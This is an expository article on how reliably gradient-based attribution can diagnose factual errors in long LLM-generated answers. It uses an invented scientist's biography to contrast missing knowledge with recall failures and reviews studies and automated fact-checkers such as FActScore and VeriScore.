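# How reliable gradient-based attribution is for explaining errors in long generated answers

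## Long answers, claims and the uses of gradients

Gradient-based attribution methods trace a neural network's output back to what influenced it. They use derivatives to estimate how much a small change in one quantity, such as the weight of a training document or a word in the prompt, would change the output. By 1980, statisticians were using influence functions to estimate how much a single data point affects a fitted model. Computer vision researchers later used gradients to mark the pixels that influenced an image classifier's decision. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these lines of work share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they trace the output back to. They also cite work that scaled gradient-based methods to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

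These methods are harder to apply to language models. When a user asks for a biography, the model may write a page that mixes true and false statements in the same confident tone. Some of the errors occur because the model never learned the fact, while others have different causes and need different fixes. Training updates a model using gradients, so it is natural to try using gradients to tell these errors apart, but it is much less clear whether they do so reliably.

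### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with only four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for", in which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Everything the model has already written, including its mistakes, therefore becomes input for what it writes next.

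The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers (often billions of them) adjusted during training. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.8 if the next word is "all", compared with about 2.5 if it is "that", which the model gave a probability of only 0.08.

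A gradient lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Suppose one parameter adds its value to the score for "all", which is the correct next word and has a probability of 0.44. The derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter is 0.44 − 1 = −0.56, so raising the parameter by 0.1 should lower the loss by about 0.056. A full recalculation gives 0.055. Multiplying the derivative by an increase of 3 gives a fall of 1.7, which is impossible because the loss started at about 0.8 and cannot go below zero. Derivatives describe the effects of small changes, and deleting a document from the training set or a sentence from an answer may not be a small change.

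Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly computing the gradient of the loss on a batch of text and moving every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In this kind of training, a document affects the finished model only through these steps.

Researchers can also compute the loss on text that the model wrote itself, treating its answer as if it were the correct continuation:

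$$L(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before it. The sum can run over the whole answer or over a few tokens that matter. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) keeps only the tokens of the main named entity, such as a person's name, so that filler words do not obscure the signal.

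### A biography with two mistakes

Suppose a user asks a model about Edda Lindqvarn, an invented and rather obscure scientist, and gets this:

Edda Lindqvarn was a Swedish botanist from Umeå. She took her doctorate at Uppsala University in 1919 and joined an expedition to Svalbard in 1924. She later taught botany at Uppsala. She retired in 1956 and died in Gothenburg.

Fact-checkers usually split such a text into claims, short statements that they can check one by one. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which presents an open-source version of a widely used checking procedure, explains that biographies became the usual test material because their contents are specific and leave little room for opinion. The six sentences about Lindqvarn yield eight claims.

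| | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lindqvarn was a Swedish botanist | True |
| 2 | She came from Umeå | True |
| 3 | She took her doctorate at Uppsala | True |
| 4 | She took it in 1919 | True |
| 5 | She joined an expedition to Svalbard in 1924 | True |
| 6 | She taught botany at Uppsala | False: she taught at Lund |
| 7 | She retired in 1956 | True |
| 8 | She died in Gothenburg | False: she died in Kiruna |

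Six claims out of eight hold up, so the procedure would score the answer at 75%.

The two false claims have different causes. No text in the training data records where Lindqvarn died, so the model had no way to learn it. Her post at Lund is in the data, and if the user asks only "Where did Edda Lindqvarn teach?", the model answers "Lund". Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call the first situation an empty shelf and the second a lost key.

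Models do make mistakes like the one about Lund. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 fairly small models 3,000 factual questions, each once on its own and once in a group of five within a longer request. When only one of a model's two answers to a question was correct, it was usually the short one. Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth.

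If the model gave "Gothenburg" a probability of 0.40 in claim 8, the loss on that word is 0.92. If it gave "Kiruna" 0.01, the loss on that word would have been 4.6. Neither figure depends on where Lindqvarn died. The loss measures how improbable a word was under the model, and a gradient measures how that loss would change. Connecting either measure to truth requires a regular link between false claims and some pattern in the gradients, or a person who reads the documents that the method identifies.

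### Training examples, earlier text and sensitivity

A researcher can take derivatives of the same loss, on the same word "Gothenburg", and use them to investigate quite different things.

Training data attribution looks for the documents that made "Gothenburg" more probable. A typical method ranks documents by comparing the gradient of the loss on the claim with the gradient on each training document, and an influence function also corrects for the curvature of the loss. Many tools rank documents without using gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares gradient methods with others that use the model's internal states, or only the words that a document and an answer have in common, and stresses that the rationales differ fundamentally. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability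 research, similarly distinguish between searching for passages that the model repeated word for word and estimating a document's influence. A document can have influence without sharing a phrase with the answer. In one of their examples, the influential documents for an English-to-Chinese translation about a dog and a frisbee were translated passages about music and film careers.

Input attribution traces an output to the text in the model's context rather than to its training data. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss has derivatives with respect to those numbers too. For claim 8, the researcher wants to know which words in the prompt and the preceding sentences raised the probability of "Gothenburg", and "Swedish" may be one of them. For claim 6, a more obvious candidate is "Uppsala", which the model had written two sentences earlier and which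 may have made "Lund" less likely. The model's own writing counts as input here. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that uses the model's attention weights, rather than gradients, to score both the intermediate reasoning that a model generates before its answer and any documents that the user supplied.

The remaining use of gradients is to detect doubtful claims. Here the size or direction of the gradient is treated as a sign of how stable the model's answer "Gothenburg" is. Liew and colleagues add a little random noise to the embeddings and measure how the gradient changes. They hypothesise that a real fact is stable under this noise because many varied texts support it, while a confident error is easily disturbed because it rests on brittle memorisation. *Grad Detect* (2026) instead looks for patterns in the gradients, layer by layer, that indicate an error.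 It beats detectors based on the model's confidence by 3 to 8 percentage points across eleven models, though on question-answering benchmarks rather than biographies. Either method could flag claim 8 as doubtful, but neither would identify the document or sentence responsible.

### Detecting, locating and explaining

These uses are easy to confuse, partly because "explain" has a broad meaning. Three tasks should be distinguished.

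Detecting an error means establishing that something in the answer is false. A detector that gives the whole Lindqvarn biography one score may do this correctly, but the reader still has eight claims to check. Locating the errors means picking out claims 6 and 8. Scoring each sentence would not quite do this, because the last sentence combines a true claim about her retirement with a false one about her death. Explaining the errors means giving the reason for each. The model got claim 8 wrong because it had never learned where Lindqvarn died, and claim 6 wrong because it had learned about Lund but failed to produce it here. The reason affects how to fix the error, since new training text about her death might repair claim 8, but the model already has the information it needs for claim 6.

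Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others. A fact-checker with a good encyclopedia can detect and locate both errors without examining the model, but won't learn why the model made them. Training data attribution has the opposite weakness. It ranks documents for claim 2, which is true, just as it does for claim 8, which is false, so a ranking doesn't indicate an error.

"Reliable" therefore has to mean different things for different uses. For detecting and locating errors, it means agreement with fact-checking. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false claim above a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1. The biography has two false claims and six true ones, so there are twelve pairs of one false and one true claim. A detector that ranks the false claim higher in nine of them scores 0.75.

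The direct test of an explanation that points to training documents is to remove the documents that supposedly produced "Gothenburg", retrain the model and see whether the word becomes less probable. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checks its scores against models retrained from scratch and reports strong agreement. Few researchers can afford to do this for a large model. Training also involves randomness, such as the order of the data, so two runs on identical documents give somewhat different models, a complication that Barez and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems. One retrained model is therefore not enough to separate the effect of a missing document from that noise.

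An explanation that points to earlier text is far easier to test. A tester can delete the sentence about the doctorate, or change its "Uppsala" to "Lund", and recompute the probability of "Uppsala" in the sentence about teaching. If the probability doesn't change, the explanation was wrong, however sensible it looked. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) treats this kind of leave-one-out effect as the quantity a method should approximate.

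Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran a test of this type on biographies by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They falsified details in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue. The share of correct claims fell from 97% to 83% in that sentence but barely changed in the rest of the biography, going from 90.8% to 91.2%. The experiment therefore did not support the popular view that one early mistake makes everything after it less accurate. However, these results are averages for false opening sentences. In the Lindqvarn case, the suspected cause is a true sentence that names the wrong university for what comes later, and only editing that answer would show whether the sentence caused the error.

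Without tests like these, explanations can only be judged by how plausible they look, which is a poor standard. A list of documents about Swedish scientists who died in Gothenburg would look like a convincing explanation of claim 8 whether or not any of them had affected the model. Input attribution has already had this problem. Barez and colleagues recount that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They also note that some methods produce results that are insensitive to the model's parameters, which means those results cannot be describing the model.

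Sensitivity scores have a milder version of the problem. A score with a high AUROC would be useful for flagging false claims, but it would not confirm the hypothesis about brittle memorisation. False claims might affect the gradients for another reason, for instance because they tend to involve rare names.

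## What it means for a claim to rest on missing knowledge

A claim rests on missing knowledge when the model never learned the fact that the claim needs. This definition is hard to apply because training produces billions of parameters but no list of facts to look up. In practice, researchers infer what a model has learned from its behaviour.

Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as stored, or "encoded", if the model can reproduce it in a setting close to its training text. They take a Wikipedia passage, cut it off just before the fact and have the model continue it. In a second version, a direct question replaces the last sentence. For each prompt $q$ they collect eight responses and compute the share that is correct, $g(q)$, leaving out the few that they cannot grade. A fact counts as known only if the model can also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in the direction of the original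 text and two in reverse:

$$\text{stored: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

Here $E_f$ contains the two passage-based prompts for fact $f$, and $Q_f$ contains the four questions. A model that fails the left condition is missing the knowledge, while one that passes it but fails the right condition has a recall failure.

Neither condition depends on whether the model's claim is true. A model with no information about Edda Lindqvarn's origins might guess "Umeå" correctly, and that claim would also rest on missing knowledge.

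### Five causes for one false claim

The Lindqvarn biography wrongly gives her place of death as Gothenburg instead of Kiruna. The original example presents missing knowledge as the cause, but other causes could have produced the same sentence.

| Cause | What the model learned | If asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Nothing usable about where she died | "Kiruna" appears only by luck |
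| Recall failure | That she died in Kiruna | Some wordings bring out "Kiruna" |
| Learned false association | That her name often appears near "Gothenburg", where she gave lectures | "Gothenburg" tends to return; "Kiruna" may appear if the model learned it too |
| False training text, faithfully learned | That she died in Gothenburg, as an encyclopedia wrongly stated | "Gothenburg", usually with confidence |
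| Faulty use of known facts | That she died at her sister's home, and that her sister lived in Kiruna | Correct answers about each fact separately |

An earlier error in the same answer can also contribute to any of these.

The causes can occur together. A model may say that Lindqvarn died in Gothenburg both because it never learned that she died in Kiruna and because it strongly associates her name with Gothenburg. New training text about her death would address the missing knowledge, but it would have to compete with the association.

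False training text is an awkward case because nothing went wrong in the learning. Xu, Yang and colleagues (*Delusions of Large Language Models*, 2025) trained models on synthetic data and found that confident errors became more common as the false text became more consistent and made up a larger share of the data. They call an error a delusion if the model is more confident in it than in its average correct answer. When confidence was measured by the probability of the answer, delusions made up 21% to 32% of five models' errors on a trivia benchmark. Many errors therefore come without any sign of doubt, though high confidence doesn't show that false training text caused them.

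Faulty use of knowledge is clearest when the prompt supplies everything the model needs. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although they presumably know that the car has to be there to be washed.

A rare fact that appeared once in training is harder to classify. Suppose one local newspaper did report Lindqvarn's death in Kiruna, and the model was trained on the report a single time. That might have raised the probability of "Kiruna" after "she died in" from 0.010 to 0.012, which would make no practical difference. If the model can still complete the newspaper's own sentence correctly most of the time, the fact is stored and the biography contains a recall failure. If it can't, the sensible label is missing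 knowledge, even though the fact was in the training data. For intermediate cases, such as a 30% success rate, the label depends on the threshold. Calderon and colleagues report that their findings hold up under other thresholds, but those findings concern totals, and an individual claim could still change category.

### Asking the same question in many wordings

The easiest way to test whether a model is missing knowledge is to ask it again. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, turned this into a procedure that needs no access to the training data. They gave factual questions from two public benchmarks to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open models. When a model answered the original question wrongly, they tried up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions such as "Output only the answer", and five settings for the randomness of the output.

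If any paraphrase produced the correct answer, Kim and colleagues classed the error as recoverable (a "semantic illusion" in their terms). If all the answers were wrong and the model never expressed doubt, they classed it as persistent (a "confabulation"). If the model never answered correctly but said at some point that it was unsure, they classed the error as uncertain. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were recoverable, 36% persistent and 2% uncertain. They assembled the questions for this study, so these shares don't estimate how common each type is in ordinary use.

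More attempts can move an error from the persistent class to the recoverable class, but never back. The rate of these moves levelled off at between 18% and 24% as the researchers added paraphrases, and about ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. The persistent share is therefore an upper limit on the knowledge that these models could not access by prompting. Some of that knowledge could still be stored in a form that no tested wording reached.

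A recoverable error does not prove solid knowledge either. For the typical recoverable question, only 17% of the paraphrases worked with Gemma and 13% with Llama. To check whether the paraphrases leaked hints, Kim and colleagues measured whether they made the correct answer more probable, and found an average effect close to zero. The model can also guess correctly by luck. If it gives "Kiruna" a probability of 0.01 and a tester draws 50 independent answers at full randomness, the chance of seeing "Kiruna" at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Kim and colleagues recommend low-randomness settings, which make such guesses rarer. The majority rule that Calderon and colleagues use would almost never count one as knowledge.

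One result suggests that many persistent errors reflect missing knowledge. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the persistent share fell from 36% to 4% and the uncertain share rose from 2% to 32%, while the recoverable share hardly changed. Methods that supply outside knowledge should repair missing knowledge, but they corrected only about 20% of persistent errors. The material they supplied may not have contained the needed fact, and the other methods corrected almost none of these errors.

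Liew and colleagues associate missing knowledge with "transient" errors, where repeated sampling produces different answers, and contrast them with "stubborn" errors, where the same wrong answer keeps coming back. This is a reasonable expectation, but consistent answers don't rule out missing knowledge. A model that knows nothing about Lindqvarn could answer "Stockholm" every time because more Swedes have died there than anywhere else.

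### Asking for the needed facts separately

Some claims depend on more than one fact, and a tester can ask about each fact separately. Hu and colleagues did this with pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, they wrote a description that fitted both scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked the model which scientist the description matched. They also asked two separate questions to test whether the model knew how that fact applied to each scientist.

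The study tested eight combinations of model and reasoning setting on 2,925 questions, using models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The model had answered both of the separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of its errors, depending on the setting. It had answered both wrongly in at most 5.50% of its errors, so a complete lack of knowledge about the decisive facts was a minor cause of error in this task.

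In another 20% to 59% of errors, depending on the setting, the model got exactly one of the two questions wrong, and one missing fact may be enough to pick the wrong scientist. Knowledge clearly helped, since with little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors on 19% of the items where it had both facts right and on 40% of the rest. The 5.50% figure therefore limits only the share of errors involving total ignorance, and the share in which some missing fact played a part could be much larger.

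Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt included both scientists' profiles. The error rate fell to at most 3.4%, and to zero in six of the eight settings. This confirms that the models could compare two profiles, but it provides little evidence about whether the facts had been missing, because a supplied profile would help a model that had never learned a fact as much as one that had failed to recall it.

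For a claim that needs only one fact, this test means asking a direct question, which shows that the error about Lund is a recall failure. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues apply the same logic on a larger scale in their comparison of short and long answers. They treat a fact as a knowledge gap if the model gets it wrong both alone and within a longer request. They tried only one wording of each short question, so their gaps include some facts that Kim and colleagues would have recovered.

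### Searching the training data

A researcher who has the training data can check whether it contains the fact. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched for the sources of false statements by a range of models and sorted the errors into three types. For Type A errors, the correct fact was in the data. For Type B, the data contained the false statement, or a true one that the model took out of context. For Type C, the data contained neither. An error can be both A and B, since the web often contains a fact along with its contradiction.

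The results varied widely by subject. When models gave senators the wrong college, the right one was often in the data. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes never overlapped, they had little relevant data to draw on, since the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Of the non-existent software packages named by OLMo, a model with public training data, 38% appeared somewhere in that data. For Llama-3-70B the figure was 72%. Many of these names belonged to something real, such as a function inside another package or a module private to one project, so they are good examples of text taken out of context.

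The search can mislead in both directions. Finding a document that states the fact shows only that the model had an opportunity to learn it, as with the newspaper report about Kiruna. Finding none is better evidence of a gap, but only if the search is complete, which it seldom is. Most developers don't publish their training data, so *HALoGEN* searched public collections of web text instead for every model except OLMo. Its searches also looked for facts as the models had stated them, so they could miss a fact that the text only implied. Counting the matching documents gives more detail than a yes or no, but it can mislead in the same two ways.

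### Errors with and without a link to the subject

Unlike these tests, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's internals to find out whether errors from missing knowledge differ there from errors that come from learned associations. The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong completion, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed.

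A large shift means the wrong answer depended on what the model had learned about the subject. For example, training text mentions Obama and Chicago together so often that a model may give Chicago as his birthplace. The researchers labelled an error an "associated hallucination" if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and an "unassociated hallucination" otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

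They then tried to detect the errors from the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next) and from two simpler signals.

| Signal (LLaMA-3-8B) | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
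| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probability of the answer, a natural measure of confidence, was no better than guessing at separating associated errors from correct answers.

When a model retrieves a fact, its early layers build up a representation of the subject, middle layers carry it to the last word of the prompt, and later layers extract an answer from it. Cheang and colleagues found strong activity along this path for both correct answers and associated errors. In unassociated errors, little information about the subject reached the last word, so the hidden states there stayed similar from one prompt to the next and formed a recognisable cluster. The hidden states therefore mainly indicated whether the model was drawing on something it had learned about the subject. A model that does so is often right, but in associated errors it is wrong. Gradient computations run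 through these same hidden states, so a gradient sensitivity score could also fail to distinguish associated errors from correct answers, although the study did not test one.

The blocking experiment measures what the wrong answer depended on, not whether the model had stored the right one, so an "unassociated" error doesn't necessarily reflect missing knowledge. Some unassociated errors might disappear under another wording, and a model that links Obama to Chicago may or may not also have learned that he was born in Honolulu. The dividing line is also somewhat arbitrary, because some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers and would count as unassociated by the same rule. The researchers analyzed only one-line completions, not long answers.

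### How common true gaps are

Calderon and colleagues provide the most direct measurement for large models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, then among the strongest models, had stored 95% to 98% of them. When these two models answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. Reasoning reduced that to 11% or 12%. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

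A perfect detector of false claims would therefore be a poor detector of missing knowledge. If it flagged every error that GPT-5.2 made on these facts, a developer who took each flag to mean that the model had never learned the fact would be wrong more than 70% of the time and would often choose the wrong remedy.

The exact share should not be applied to biographies. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model can also answer in reverse, for example by naming the botanist when given her university and her expedition. GPT-5 could recall 83% of its stored facts when asked directly, but only 74% in reverse. A model writing a biography starts from the name, so requiring reverse recall probably inflates the number of recall failures.

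Smaller models have far more true gaps in their knowledge. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found results consistent with this in models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In nearly all of these models, the short and long answers to a question were both right or both wrong 73% to 78% of the time, and they were more often both wrong than both right. Roughly three-fifths or more of the errors in long answers were therefore also errors when the model was asked the question on its own.

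Defenders of the missing-knowledge explanation can fairly reply that the mix of causes depends on the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) introduces a set of 3,000 questions. Some are about invented entities or about events after the model's training ended, so any confident answer to those questions rests on missing knowledge. The study by Hu and colleagues is near the other extreme, because its pairs consist of scientists with Wikipedia entries and the researchers exclude open-ended fabrication from its scope.

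Natural questions show the same dependence. Cheang and colleagues divided their subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so the associated share of all errors rose from about 1% to almost 30%. In an older study that fits this pattern, *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify false sentences it had written on request. It caught more of them when the facts were popular.

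For the larger models, the reply is right that obscure facts are more often missing, but weaker on how much this matters. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, so the share of missing facts was eleven times as high for the obscure pages (5.5% against 0.5%). But the model could directly recall only 63% of the obscure facts it had stored. Recall failures therefore made up about 35% of all the obscure facts, roughly six times the share that were missing.

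However, page views are an imperfect guide to what a model saw in training, and a fact from a little-read page may have appeared many times in the training data. Someone like Lindqvarn, with no Wikipedia page and perhaps a single newspaper report about her, is more obscure than anyone in that sample, and true gaps in the model's knowledge could be much more common in her biography.

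## How claim-by-claim fact-checking labels a long answer

To test whether gradients can identify the false claims in a biography, researchers need to know which claims are false. Labeling claims by hand is slow and expensive, so they mostly use automated fact-checkers, which combine a language model with a search engine. These checkers also make mistakes, which can make a gradient method look better or worse than it is.

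### Splitting, rewriting, searching and judging

The usual checker works in four steps. It first splits the answer into claims, like the eight claims about Edda Lindqvarn. It then rewrites each claim to make sense alone, turning "She retired in 1956" into "Edda Lindqvarn retired in 1956". Next, it searches an encyclopedia or the web for relevant passages. Finally, it uses a language model to classify whether the passages support the claim.

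Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give the standard formulas for turning these verdicts into a score. If an answer makes $n$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

Factual precision, $P$, is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Recall up to $K$ compares the number of supported claims with a target, $K$, so that a model can't get a perfect score by writing one safe sentence. $F_1@K$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is zero if the evidence supports none of the claims.

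For the Lindqvarn biography, $S$ is 6 and $n$ is 8, so precision is 0.75. With a target of 8 claims, recall and $F_1@K$ are also 0.75. With a target of 12, recall falls to 0.50 and $F_1@K$ to 0.60. With a target of 6, recall rises to 1.00 and $F_1@K$ to 0.86.

Nobody knows how many facts a good biography of Lindqvarn should contain, so researchers usually derive that number, $K$, from the answers of the models they are comparing. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses the median number of supported claims. This makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the study. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored one set of biographies with several values of $K$ and got an $F_1@K$ of 0.44 at $K=5$ and 0.33 at $K=29$. Precision doesn't depend on $K$, but for testing attribution, the verdicts on individual claims matter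 more than either score.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the basic method in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators then split the biographies into claims and checked each one against English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42% of the claims by InstructGPT, 58% by ChatGPT and 71% by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Labeling whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

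The annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, but overall scores can be close even when individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. One variant estimated PerplexityAI's overall score to within 0.8 points, yet its F1 for identifying individual unsupported claims was only 0.66. (F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were really unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that were flagged.) A checker can therefore be accurate enough to rank language models and still produce poor labels for testing attribution.

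In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It added the rewriting step, a filter for irrelevant claims and the recall target $K$. It was also slow, taking 28 minutes and costing $0.49 per answer when Zhao and colleagues measured it.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that earlier checkers extracted everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". Their method extracts only claims about a specific event or state that a reliable source could confirm. The model that extracts the claims is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace "she" with a name as it extracts each claim. Human raters preferred the resulting claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

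Song and colleagues also had annotators judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, usually because the results did not address part of the claim. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive cases into a single "unsupported" label. In this sample, the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims under that label. Some of the others were presumably also false, but the label does not establish that they were.

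VeriScore is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) based a faster checker on it, and *Only Say What You Know* runs it with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Agreement with human judges

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two human annotators, FActScore biographies | 88% to 96% |
| Automated FActScore and human majority | 70% |
| SAFE and human majority | 84% |
| BAFE and human majority | 89% |
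| Two human annotators, VeriScore claims | 78% |
| VeriScore and the claims on which both annotators agreed | 84% |

The three comparisons with a human majority come from Zhao and colleagues, who tested the checkers on 786 claims from biographies. BAFE, their own method, checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim. Their annotators could use the whole internet, which puts FActScore, designed to measure support from one Wikipedia page, at a disadvantage.

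The last two rows are from an audit by Amatya and colleagues, two of whom labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so the 84% doesn't carry over to ordinary answers. The lower accuracy on rejected claims is especially important here because an attribution test depends mostly on those claims.

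The score also depends on which model judges the claims. Lage and Ostermann's open-source checker ranked models almost exactly as the original FActScore had, with a correlation above 0.99, but it scored GPT-4 at 50%, compared with 73% or 60% under the two original versions. When they used OLMo as the judge, InstructGPT's biographies scored 67%, while human annotators scored them at 42%.

### Where the wrong labels come from

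The first source of error is splitting an answer into claims. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, point out that there is no agreed definition of an atomic fact, and ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". In their small study of German administrative documents, people and language models disagreed about how finely to divide the text, even after several rounds of detailed instructions. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

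The same text can get a different score depending on how a checker splits it into claims. Suppose the checker divides the claim that Lindqvarn taught botany at Uppsala into three: she taught, she taught botany, and she taught at Uppsala. Only the last is false, so the biography's precision rises from 75% (six of eight claims true) to 80% (eight of ten).

Claims can also lose their context. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to. VeriScore reduces this problem by using more of the surrounding text.

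Weak search seems to cause more wrong verdicts than lost context does. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by their best claim-level judge. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. Another 17% came from irrelevant passages, and 7% from lost context. Some claims are hard to check from passages at all. Confirming that an actor did not appear in a film, for example, may require reading the whole page.

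The choice of evidence can change a model's measured precision more than retraining the model does. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five methods that are supposed to make models more factual, and found almost no significant improvement. But switching the evidence from web search to the subject's Wikipedia page lowered the original model's measured precision on biographies from 35% to 14%. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, tested the same model on a smaller set of biographies with their own retrieval system and got 8%. Much of the difference between these figures must come from the checkers, though the people and prompts were not identical.

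This is a particular problem for obscure subjects. Lindqvarn has no Wikipedia page, and a search engine might miss an old newspaper report of her expedition to Svalbard, in which case a checker would reject a true claim. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for 3. Models are also most likely to lack knowledge about these people, so the labels are least reliable in the cases that matter most for a test of missing knowledge.

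### Importance, structure and exact words

Precision gives every claim the same weight. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model falsify the most important fact in each of thousands of answers, for example by making Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. FActScore's ratings dropped by only about 5% to 7%. Their alternative metrics label some claims as vital and score those separately.

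To measure recall, Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each fact that an answer should contain for its relevance to the question and its centrality to the topic, then use the ratings as weights. An answer that includes a fact with a weight of 1 and omits one with a weight of 0.25 gets a recall of 80% rather than the unweighted 50%. These weights change how much an error affects the score but not which claims are false, so they have little effect on a test of attribution.

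Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*. They argue that a flat list of independent claims misrepresents what makes an answer good. An account of how an object reached its modern form can get every milestone right but put them in the wrong order. A question about dishes that use some ingredient has many acceptable answers, none of them required. Their benchmark, GAMUT, therefore starts from a structured description of a complete answer and uses fixed rules to convert it into simple checks. The best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%.

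GAMUT also penalizes a false statement more than an omission. A contradicted check counts as minus two in the numerator and two checks in the denominator. If a rubric had one equally important check for each of the eight Lindqvarn facts, her biography would score (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2. Leaving out her university post and place of death would raise the score to 6 / 8 = 0.75.

When a model omits something or puts true statements in the wrong order, its answer may contain no false claim. An attribution method that takes the gradient of the loss on a false claim then has no obvious starting point.

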